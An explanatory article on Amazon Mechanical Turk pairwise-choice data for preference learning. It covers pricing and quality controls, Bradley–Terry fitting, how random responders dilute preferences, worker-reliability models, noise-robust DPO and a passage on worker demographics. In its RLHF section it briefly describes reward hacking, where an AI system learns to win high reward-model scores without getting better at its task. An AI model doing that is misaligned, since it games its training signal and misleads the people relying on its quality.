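# Pairwise-choice data from Amazon Mechanical Turk for preference learning: validity, worker diversity and quality controls

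## Mechanical Turk and learning from pairwise choices

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was an online marketplace for small paid tasks that Amazon opened in 2005 and permanently closed on 30 September 2026. People and organisations, known as requesters, posted tasks that took seconds or minutes, and workers did them, often for a few cents each. The marketplace was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) pointed out that this count was not recent.

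Researchers were among the heaviest users of pairwise choices on Mechanical Turk, in which a worker sees two options, such as two images, two slogans or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one or the one they prefer. A statistical model can turn thousands of these picks into a score for every option, and AI developers use such scores to train their systems. The datasets still exist after the end of the marketplace, and it is still unclear how far they should be trusted.

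### How a task ran

Amazon called each job a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. In a pairwise study, one HIT might hold a single pair or a whole page of them. According to Amazon's *HIT attributes*, the requester wrote a title and description, set the reward in dollars, and chose how many workers could answer and how long each had to finish after accepting the task. Workers browsed the list of tasks, accepted one, submitted an answer and could go straight on to another task of the same type.

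Rewards ranged from nothing to $60 or more, but Pew Research Center (2016) put most of them below 10 cents. Requesters also paid Amazon a commission, which was 10% until July 2015, according to *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees* (2015), a notice from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. After that Amazon took 20%, or 40% when ten or more workers answered the same task. If a researcher paid five workers 5 cents each to judge each of 1,000 pairs, the workers would receive $250 and Amazon $50. With ten workers per pair, the workers would receive $500 and Amazon $200, raising the total cost of each judgement from 6 cents to 7.

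According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, requesters had up to 30 days to accept or reject work, after which it was approved automatically. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, a requester needed "good cause" to reject an answer, and a rejection cancelled the payment. Amazon took no responsibility for screening workers or requesters, or for settling their disputes. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026), who relied on MTurk as a full-time job and later organised its workers, described mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms.

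A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters used this rate to decide who could take their tasks, and Amazon's example was a 95% minimum. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, the system showed every worker's rate as 100% until that worker had submitted 100 assignments, because a single rejection would change the rate too much when there were few submissions. A newcomer with ninety careless submissions therefore passed any approval-rate filter, unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks. The system also approved unreviewed work automatically, so an approved answer had not necessarily been checked.

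Requesters could also filter workers by location, using the address each worker had given Amazon. For an extra 5% of the reward, they could restrict a task to workers with the Masters qualification. Amazon granted this to the workers its statistical models ranked highest, based on approval rates, time on the platform, variety of work and other data, and could revoke it. Workers could not apply for it. These built-in filters all relied on workers' records or on what workers had declared, so requesters had to build their own tests to judge the answers to the current task.

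Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. In late August it announced the closure on the site's homepage, saying that the decision came "following an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no specific reason and named no official replacement, which left customers to move to other platforms such as Prolific. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions.

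### Why researchers ask for choices and not scores

Pairwise choices avoid a problem with ratings, which is that people use scales differently. If workers rate ten slogans from 0 to 100, one worker's 70 may be another's 50, and the same worker may grow stricter over an hour. Asking which of two slogans is better removes the scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual justification for this approach, that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. The drawback is that each choice carries only a single bit of information, while a rating can take about a hundred values and a full set of ratings also gives the order.

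Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the idea on MTurk. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each and randomly assigned each person to give either numbers or choices. To make the two kinds of answer comparable, they converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had given the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error.

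| Task | Error with choices | Error with scores | Median time with choices | Median time with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
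| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choices did better on every task and took less time. If people compared two things by first scoring each one privately, the converted scores should have been about as accurate as the direct choices. They were often much less accurate, so Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare things that way.

The result is weaker for preferences than for facts. Five of the tasks had known right answers. The tasks on tagline quality and image relevance did not, so "error" in those two meant only how often workers disagreed with one another. In the tagline task, the closest to a question of taste, the gap was two percentage points between groups of roughly fifty people.

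Lower noise per answer does not by itself make choices better than scores, because each choice also carries less information. The same paper analyses this trade-off. With *n* answers, *d* options and noise σ in a single answer, the best possible method for scores has a worst-case average squared error of *d*σ²/*n*. The error for choices is also proportional to *d*σ²/*n*, where σ is the noise in a comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved the same scaling for a wider class of models. Collecting more answers therefore helps both methods at the same rate, and the better one is whichever has sufficiently low noise per answer. The proofs only place the constant for choices within a wide range, so they do not establish how low the noise must be for choices to give the smaller error. The 2014 paper recommended trying both formats on a few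 questions with known answers, which is hard to do when the questions are about what people like.

### From choices to a preference model

The standard tool for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score *s* and makes the chance that a person chooses A over B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

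If A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Fitting the model reverses this calculation by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 73 of 100 workers choose A over B, and 73 of another 100 choose B over C. The fitted scores for A and B differ by about 1, as do those for B and C, so the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C, even though nobody has judged that pair. A study can therefore rank many options from a fraction of the possible pairs, as long as some chain of comparisons links every option to every other.

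A fixed list of scores doesn't cover new texts, so AI developers replace it with a neural network that computes a score from a prompt and an answer. For each recorded choice, the training procedure subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference into the probability the network gave that choice. It then adjusts the network to raise these probabilities across the dataset. The trained network, called a preference model, can score answers that no person has seen.

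In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference model takes the place of the human judges and is called a reward model. The AI system in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this cycle many times. Mistakes that the reward model has learned from people's choices can pass into the finished system. The system can also learn to get high scores without getting better at its job, which is called reward hacking. MTurk workers made some of the choices in one well-known dataset for RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

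Fitting produces scores even when no set of scores could match the choices. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training finds the closest approximation the model allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. A successful fit is therefore not evidence that the workers shared a scale of values or were paying attention.

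### Four questions inside the word "validity"

The 73% in the example could come from very different crowds. All 100 workers might lean towards A, each picking it about three times in four. Or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Or 46 might have read the options and all chosen A, while the other 54 were random responders, workers whose choices do not depend on the options shown, and half of those chose A by chance. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap of 1 to all three crowds. Whether the data are valid depends on which of four questions the researcher is asking.

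The 54 random responders did not pay attention, so their answers provide no information about A or B. An attention check, such as an instruction to pick a named option, can catch some such workers, though a worker may read the check and skim everything else.

Researchers can test whether a worker chooses consistently by showing the same pair twice. Unless they swap the sides the second time, a worker who always clicks the left-hand option will look perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is not always a sign of carelessness, because an attentive worker may choose differently the second time when the two options are almost equally appealing.

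Choices can be checked against an outside standard, such as a measured fact or an expert's verdict, because attentive and consistent workers can still be wrong. In the spelling task above, the workers who gave choices were wrong 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The error rate alone is not enough to tell whether the task was hard or the workers hurried.

Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the people whose preferences a researcher wants to learn, and collecting more careful answers from the same kind of worker does not fix this. Amazon sold filters for traits such as age, gender and political affiliation, based on what workers reported about themselves. Restricting a task to one age group cost 50 cents per answer, ten times the reward for a five-cent judgement.

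Most checks on crowd work compare answers with a known truth, so they fit preferences badly. A photograph usually either shows a dog or does not, but no fact makes it wrong to like the plainer of two slogans, so the researcher cannot compute the usual measure of accuracy. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which tested ranking methods on MTurk data, needed questions with an "objective and verifiable ground truth", so it used city distances, piano notes and spelling mistakes. The method in Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* likewise begins with tasks whose answers the requester already knows. Tests like these can show that a worker is able and willing to do careful work, but they reveal much less about whether the worker's tastes are stable or typical.

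Approval and rejection were similarly difficult to apply to preferences. Requesters could reject an answer they believed was wrong, but they had little except their own taste by which to judge a preference. Workers worried about their approval rates therefore had some reason to guess which option the requester favoured. Disagreement between workers is also hard to interpret. The 29% disagreement in the tagline task may reflect haste, close calls or real differences in taste. The appropriate response would be to discard answers in the first case, collect more in the second, and model more than one set of preferences in the third.

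## Mathematical models and simulations: what careless answers do and what can be recovered

Haste is the easiest cause of disagreement between workers to analyse, at least when workers answer completely at random, because random answers favour neither option.

### How random answers dilute a preference

Suppose that a share *e* of the answers comes from random responders, and that the other workers choose A over B with probability *p*. Half of the random answers go to A, so A's recorded win rate *q* is

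q = (1 − e)p + e/2

If 30% of responders choose at random, a true win rate of 80% is observed as 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.15, or 71%. More generally, if a share e choose at random, a true win rate p is observed as q, where q − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½), so every lead over 50% shrinks in the same proportion. Larger Bradley–Terry score gaps shrink by a larger proportion than smaller ones, because near the top of the logistic curve a small fall in the win rate means a large fall in the gap.

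| True win rate | Recorded rate at e = 0.3 | True score gap | Fitted score gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 70% |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 37% |

A's recorded rate cannot exceed 85%, however good A is, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.73. A reward model trained on such choices would understate the difference between a good answer and a terrible one more than it would understate the difference between two good ones. An AI system trained to score well on that reward model could then put too much weight on small improvements.

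Random responders leave most of the gap between a close pair intact, but detecting it takes more votes. If a share e of responders answer at random, the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − e. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1/(1 − e)² times as many votes, or about twice as many at e = 0.3. If attentive workers choose A 55% of the time, a lead of two standard errors takes about 400 votes with no random responders and about 816 with 30%. A researcher who could identify and drop the random responders would need to pay for only 571 answers, 400 of them usable.

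Whole rankings require the same increase in comparisons. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* analyses ranking options by how many comparisons they win, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Each option's score is its chance of beating an option drawn at random. Counting wins finds the best *k* of *n* options with high probability if the last option inside the group scores at least 8√(log n / m) above the first one outside it, where *m* is the expected number of comparisons per option. With 1/7 in place of 8, no method that uses only the wins and losses succeeds reliably in every case. Evenly spread random responders multiply the difference in scores by 1 − e, so *m* has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e)² to make up for them.

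A researcher who knows *e* can reverse the dilution with p = (q − e/2)/(1 − e), which turns the recorded 71% back into 80%. The correction increases the sampling error along with the lead, so it doesn't recover the lost precision.

### When the ranking survives

Random answers pull each pair's expected vote split towards 50% but never past it. If workers compare all pairs equally often and the rate of careless answers is the same for every pair, ranking items by their number of wins gives the right order once there are enough votes.

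When some workers answer at random, a sparse set of comparisons can rank items in the wrong order, because random answers shrink large score gaps more than small ones. Suppose the true scores are 3 for A, 2.8 for B, 1.4 for D and 0 for C, and workers compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 30% random responders, the gap of 3 between A and C shrinks to 1.49, while the two gaps of 1.4 shrink to 0.90 each. The fitted scores are then 1.81 for B and 1.49 for A, so B wrongly ranks above A. More votes on these three pairs would not correct the error.

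Carelessness can also reverse a ranking when it affects some items more than others. If attentive workers prefer A to C 80% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, A should rank above B. But if 40% of the answers comparing A with C are random, perhaps because A is a long text that many workers skim, and only 10% of those comparing B with C are, the recorded rates are 68% and 72.5%, ranking B above A.

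The effect of position bias depends on whether the requester randomizes the sides on which options A and B appear. If the sides are random, a worker who always clicks left picks A half the time and moves its share of the votes toward 50%, as any other random responder would. If A always appears on the left, that worker always votes for A. Then, if attentive workers choose A 45% of the time and a fifth of the crowd always clicks left, A wins with 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2, or 56%.

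Mistakes that workers share are harder to prevent by design. Suppose 60% of attentive readers prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of the crowd picks the longer one without reading either. The shorter answer gets 0.7 × 0.60, or 42% of the votes, so it loses. These careless workers agree with one another and give the same answer each time, so getting a second opinion or repeating the question would not expose them.

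### Three explanations for one result

A win rate alone cannot distinguish the kinds of crowd described earlier, but asking the same workers again can. Each of these three crowds gives A 58% of the votes:

| Crowd | A's share of votes | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 58% of the time | 58% | 51% |
| 60% of workers favour A and 40% favour B, each choosing their favourite 90% of the time | 58% | 82% |
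| 80% of workers click at random and the rest choose A 90% of the time | 58% | 56% |

The last column is the chance that a worker makes the same choice twice. For the first crowd it is 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%. In the second, every worker has a 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, chance of repeating their choice, whichever option they favour. In the third, four fifths of the workers repeat their choice half the time and one fifth repeat it 82% of the time.

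These figures assume that workers don't remember their first answer and that the random clickers choose afresh each time. If the 80% always clicked left instead, workers' two answers would match 96% of the time when the pair was repeated with the sides unchanged, but only 16% of the time with the sides swapped.

The divided crowd can be identified after a few dozen repeats, but separating 51% from 56% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 repeats. Following each worker across many pairs is more efficient. Over twenty repeated pairs with similarly clear differences, an attentive worker from the third crowd would make the same choice both times on about sixteen pairs, and a random clicker on about ten.

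### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit cannot use repeated answers in this way, because it ignores who gave them. It only finds the closest approximation to the recorded win rates. Pukdee and colleagues show that this approximation minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the comparisons in the data. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

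More data from the same crowd therefore brings the fit closer to the diluted rates, not to attentive workers' preferences. Dilution can also produce win rates that no set of Bradley–Terry scores matches exactly. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and 30% of workers answer at random. A then beats B 66% of the time, and B beats C equally often, which implies a score gap of 0.67 for each pair. With those gaps, A should beat C 79% of the time, but the diluted rate is 77%. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs workers compare, even if their preferences stay the same. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighbouring options 0.62 apart, and if they never compare A with C, it puts them 0.67 apart.

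Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the winning source is to produce it than the losing source. A developer who pairs a strong model's outputs with a weak model's, and labels the strong model's as winners, would get this perfect fit without asking anyone for a preference.

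How quickly a fit learns the right order depends on the size of the gaps between the options' scores and how well the comparisons connect the options. In simulations with sixteen items, Pukdee and colleagues found that spacing the scores evenly, which widens the smallest gaps, raised accuracy most when data were scarce. Choosing comparisons to improve the connections helped when the gaps were already large, but could not compensate for gaps that were too small. Random responders in crowd work shrink the gaps, and choosing pairs carefully may not make up for that.

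### Estimating each worker's reliability

The alternative is to use the worker identities that the ordinary fit throws away. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which estimates a reliability parameter η for each worker along with a score for each option. The parameter is the chance that the worker reports the true preference and not its opposite. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the chance that worker *k* chooses A over B is

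P(A over B) = η_k σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_B − s_A)

At η = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 the chance is 50% for every pair, so the worker's answers have no effect on the scores. Near η = 0 the worker is reliably wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the model reverses their answers. Setting e = 2(1 − η) turns the equation into the dilution formula, so a worker with η = 0.85 behaves like someone who answers 30% of the questions at random.

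The fitting program starts with every η at 1 and finds the best scores, as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the η that makes each worker's answers most probable, refits the scores using these values, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Chen and colleagues also add an imaginary option that wins once and loses once against every real option. Without it, the scores of a group of options that never lost to the rest would grow without limit.

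This procedure cannot distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so good workers with one ranking fit the data exactly as well as reliably wrong workers with the opposite ranking. Starting every η at 1 selects one of the two rankings by assuming that most workers are good.

Chen and colleagues tested that assumption on simulated crowds of 100 workers, with ten workers judging each of 400 pairs drawn from 100 objects. The table shows the share of all pairs of objects that each method ordered correctly.

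| Average η of the crowd | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, every η starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, η starting from five gold comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When most workers were reliably wrong, Crowd-BT reversed the ranking, and five gold comparisons (pairs with known answers) were enough to correct it. The large gain at an average η of 0.50 should be read more cautiously. Individual workers in that simulation varied widely, and the model could reverse the answers of the many whose η was well below 0.5. If every worker had answered at random, the answers would have held no information about the ranking. Good and bad workers were also equally likely, so without the gold comparisons it was a matter of chance whether the ranking came out in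 the right direction.

Another family of models puts the reliability parameter inside the logistic function. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this "Boltzmann-rational" form, in which β runs from −1 to 1:

P(A over B) = σ(β_k (s_A − s_B))

In the Boltzmann-rational model, a worker with β = 1 follows the shared scores, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 follows the reverse order. This model differs from Crowd-BT on easy pairs. A Crowd-BT worker with η = 0.85 and a Boltzmann-rational worker with β = 0.65 both choose the better option about 66% of the time when the score gap is 1. When the gap is 6, the Crowd-BT worker is right 85% of the time and the Boltzmann-rational worker 98%. Crowd-BT therefore describes a person who sometimes stops paying attention, while the Boltzmann-rational model describes one who always pays attention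 but has trouble seeing small differences.

The scale of this model is also ambiguous, because doubling every score and halving every β changes none of the probabilities. A β of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by centring the scores on zero and setting their root-mean-square size to 1. They start every β at 0.8, which again assumes a mostly competent crowd.

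Their fitting method, BoRaEM, replaces the awkward logistic curve with a parabola in each round, so that every update has an exact formula. For each recorded choice, let *d* be the winner's current score minus the loser's. The program calculates a weight κ = tanh(βd/2)/(2βd), which is ¼ when βd is zero. It then updates each worker's parameter with

β = ½ Σd / (Σκd² + 1)

The sums run over that worker's choices, and the 1 pulls β towards zero for workers with few answers. The program then uses the new β values to solve a set of linear equations for the scores, and begins another round. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes another Bradley–Terry model that includes rater quality and has exact updates of this kind.

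One answer can change a worker's β a lot. Suppose two workers judge the same three pairs, with score gaps of 2, 1 and 0.2, and each makes one mistake. If β starts at 0.8 for both, the first update lowers it to 0.67 for the worker who misjudged the closest pair and to −0.19 for the worker who misjudged the easiest. A mistake on an easy pair is sensible evidence of inattention when there are hundreds of answers, but with only three, a single slip can determine how the worker is rated.

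Neither model separates a worker who always clicks left from any other random responder. For such workers Crowd-BT gives an η near 0.5 and ignores everything they submit, including the answers they thought about. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed Factor-BT to keep those answers. It treats each worker as a mixture of two processes:

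P(A over B) = σ(γ_k) σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − σ(γ_k)) σ(x · r_k)

The worker compares the options with probability σ(γ) and otherwise reacts to features that should not matter. The vector *x* lists these features, such as the position of A (+1 for left, −1 for right), and *r* holds the strength of the worker's reaction to each. The program adjusts all the parameters together by gradient methods.

Factor-BT can correct only for features that the requester has recorded and judged irrelevant. Screen position is an easy case. A page's design is harder, because it may be a distraction in a study of search relevance but a legitimate reason for preferring one website to another.

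### Tests with real and simulated workers

Bugakova and colleagues tested their model, Factor-BT, on judgements about which of two passages is harder to read. They added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real worker. Only Factor-BT stayed stable, and it was also the most accurate before any were added. A second test used comparisons of Google and Yandex search results, with a mixture of added workers who always chose the left side and workers who always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT then looked more stable than Factor-BT, although it models neither bias. The results from their simulated data are hard to interpret, because the recovered scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, yet the reported accuracy of the ranking was 0.51, close to chance.

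Shejole and colleagues compared eight methods on the same reading data and on a larger set of photographs. For the reading data, 624 workers on CrowdFlower, another platform, made 11,763 usable comparisons of 472 passages, with standard reading levels as the ground truth. The photographs come from a dataset published by Toloka, a competitor of MTurk. In that dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, with real ages as the ground truth.

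| Method | Face ages, pairs in the right order | Reading difficulty, pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Boltzmann-rational, earlier method (HBTL) | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Boltzmann-rational, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face data, the best method beat the model from 1952 by 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, so little carelessness remained. Most of the remaining errors probably have another source. For example, someone who looks young for their age misleads careful workers too, and no reliability parameter can correct that. BoRaEM's main advantage over the older way of fitting the same model was speed. It took under 7 seconds, while the older method took 83.

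The gain on the reading data was about two points, in line with the original Crowd-BT study, in which Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8% on a slightly different version of the same data. In the same study, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting lowered accuracy to 66.9%. A majority vote treats a 3–2 result like a unanimous one and so discards information about how close the pair was.

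The results changed when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the face data. These workers answered at random, always chose one side, or gave inverted answers, and a further test mixed all three types. They made up as much as 44.4% of the crowd. The Boltzmann-rational methods were the most robust, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking deteriorated sharply, and Crowd-BT came between them. The paper is inconsistent about Factor-BT, placing it with the more robust methods in the main results and with those that degraded in an appendix.

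The dilution formula shows how much the type of bad worker matters. For close pairs, the useful information in a dataset is proportional to the number of votes times the square of the factor by which the leads shrink. Adding 80 random responders to 100 attentive workers leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 1.8 × (1/1.8)², or 56%, of its original information. Adding 80 workers who invert their answers leaves 1.8 × (0.2/1.8)², or about 2%. Part of the advantage of reliability models in such tests therefore comes from including workers who invert their answers, which requires knowing the right ones. A misread instruction could have this effect, but people hurrying to finish would mostly behave like random responders.

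Reliability models can do harm when they have too little data. Shejole and colleagues simulated 100 items and 500 workers, varying the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 100,000. When comparisons were scarce and no workers were adversarial, simpler methods ranked the items more accurately. With 2,000 comparisons, a reliability model has to estimate 500 extra parameters from only four answers per worker. A cap on each worker's answers, like the 40 in the reading study, keeps a few people from dominating the data but leaves less evidence about each of them.

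The case for using BoRaEM on real data rests on the experiments, because its mathematical guarantees do not settle how it behaves on such data. Each round raises the likelihood until the method reaches a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. The stronger theorem, that each update comes close to the best available one, requires the number of comparisons to be at least on the order of the number of workers times the number of items. The face data have about 37 million worker-item combinations but only 250,249 comparisons. The theorem also assumes scores between −0.1 and 0.1, which means that even a perfect worker would choose the better option at most 55% of the time.

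Estimates of worker reliability can also guide how a requester spends a labelling budget. Chen and colleagues used their model to select both the next pair and the worker who would judge it, balancing the information to be gained about the options against the information to be gained about the worker. In simulations where the selection didn't account for worker quality, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because too many pairs went to bad workers. On the reading data, their method reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost. The method works only if the requester can assign pairs to particular workers as needed.

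### Minority tastes and low reliability

All these models measure reliability as agreement with one shared ranking. Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, object that differences between people depend on what each person likes and are not random errors. A model that assumes a single ranking cannot represent a careful worker with unusual taste.

The divided crowd from earlier shows how serious this can be. Suppose that 60% of workers favour A and 40% favour B, that each worker chooses their favourite 90% of the time, and that the two groups disagree in the same way on every other pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would estimate that A wins 58% of the time, which matches the votes. Crowd-BT can reproduce the same answers perfectly by giving the majority η = 1, the minority η = 0, and A a lead of 2.20, but it would then give A a 90% chance of winning.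 The whole increase would come from counting the minority's votes for B as evidence for A.

A minority that agreed with the majority on most pairs would get an intermediate value of η. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes how related models reduce the influence of workers with low reliability parameters, on the grounds that their comparisons are nearly random. That reasoning is mistaken for workers with a minority taste, because their comparisons follow a pattern that the shared ranking leaves out.

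The objection is much weaker for questions with a right answer, since a worker who keeps getting ages wrong is a poor judge of age. Chen and colleagues designed Crowd-BT to recover a gold-standard ranking, and the problem arises when researchers apply it to taste. Researchers could stop the model from reversing anyone's votes by forbidding values of η below 0.5, but the minority in the example above would then end up at 0.5 and have no influence.

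Simpson and Gurevych's own solution is to estimate a consensus and personal preferences together. Their model, crowdGPPL, gives option *a* the following score for person *j*:

f(a, j) = t(a) + Σ v_c(a) w_c(j)

Here *t* is the consensus, each *v* is a pattern of taste that some people share, and *w* is how strongly person *j* follows that pattern. In a study of books, one pattern might be a liking for science fiction. The model can also use descriptions of the options, such as numerical summaries of a text, to predict choices about options nobody has judged.

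They tested it on pairwise choices that they derived from people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, so the differences between people reflected taste much more than carelessness.

| Training data | One shared ranking | Separate model for each person | crowdGPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs per person | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 20 pairs per person | 65% | 83% | 84% |

The figures are the share of each person's held-out choices that the model predicted correctly. Extra data did not improve the shared ranking, because it was already as good as a single ranking could be. With 20 pairs per person, most of the improvement came from modelling people separately. Sharing information between people helped more when each had given only five answers.

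The gain was smaller on a crowdsourced task in which workers judged which of two online arguments was more convincing. A method based on Crowd-BT predicted the consensus with 75% accuracy, a model that ignored differences between workers reached 77%, and crowdGPPL reached 79%. Estimating each worker's reliability therefore did not help here, although the Crowd-BT method worked in two stages, which may have reduced its accuracy. The three methods predicted individual workers' choices with 69%, 71% and 72% accuracy, respectively.

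Personal models have the opposite risk, because they can treat a careless habit as a taste. A worker who always picks the longer text without reading it would look like someone who likes long texts. Repeated questions help identify random responders, who contradict themselves half the time, whereas people with minority tastes are mostly consistent. For questions of preference, self-consistency is therefore a better guide to attention than agreement with the majority, but it cannot distinguish workers who read the options from those who consistently use a shortcut.

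### Training language models on noisy choices

Some AI developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. Its loss is low when the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Noise-robust versions correct this loss for wrong labels, usually without using information about individual workers.

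*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out one of them, robust DPO. It assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the terms for the reversed labels cancel and leave the loss that clean data would have given. The flip rate ε is half the share of random responders, because half of their answers match the true preference. The 30% of random responders in the earlier examples therefore corresponds to ε = 0.15, and the guide's range of 5% to 20% flipped labels for most real annotation corresponds to 10% to 40% random responders. As ε approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero and the labels carry almost no information about the true preference. The formula does not estimate ε, so the developer has to supply it.

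Experiments with artificially flipped labels show modest benefits from noise-resistant training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), standard DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40% of the labels flipped. The paper's alternative, Dr. DPO, fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Its lead was already 2.6 points with no added flips and grew only to 3.6 points, so most of it did not come from resisting them. The paper attributes the initial lead to wrong labels already in the original dataset.

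*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested labels that record how strong a preference is. On a planning task, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered ordinary DPO's win rate against Google's PaLM 2-L from 83.0% to 79.6%, and that of the proposed method, GDPO, from 84.3% to 81.1%. A 30% flip rate is equivalent to 60% of responders answering at random, yet even ordinary DPO lost less than four points. This fits the theory that evenly spread noise leaves the order of options intact.

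Flips are easier to handle when they are spread evenly across pairs, as the example of the skimmed long text showed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair and estimates it from features of the annotation task. The method separates what a person intended from outside influences that may have reversed the recorded choice. To apply it, a developer needs features that predict people's mistakes, not just disagreement between them.

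## Surveys of the workers: who they were and whom they represented

Even when workers choose carefully, their choices show only their own preferences. Amazon published no demographic profile of its workers, and researchers had no list from which to draw a random sample, so they posted questionnaires as paid tasks. Pew Research Center considered this the best method known. The answers come from workers who noticed the questionnaire, thought the pay worthwhile and were willing to describe themselves.

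### Country, age and income

*Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) combined six of these surveys, which ran from March 2008 to November 2009 and had between 300 and 1,010 respondents each. Indian workers made up 5% of respondents in November 2008 and 36% a year later. Over the series the crowd also became younger, poorer and more male, because the newcomers differed from the American workers, who had not changed much. In November 2009, American respondents were 35 on average and 63% were women, while Indian respondents were 26 on average and 66% were men.

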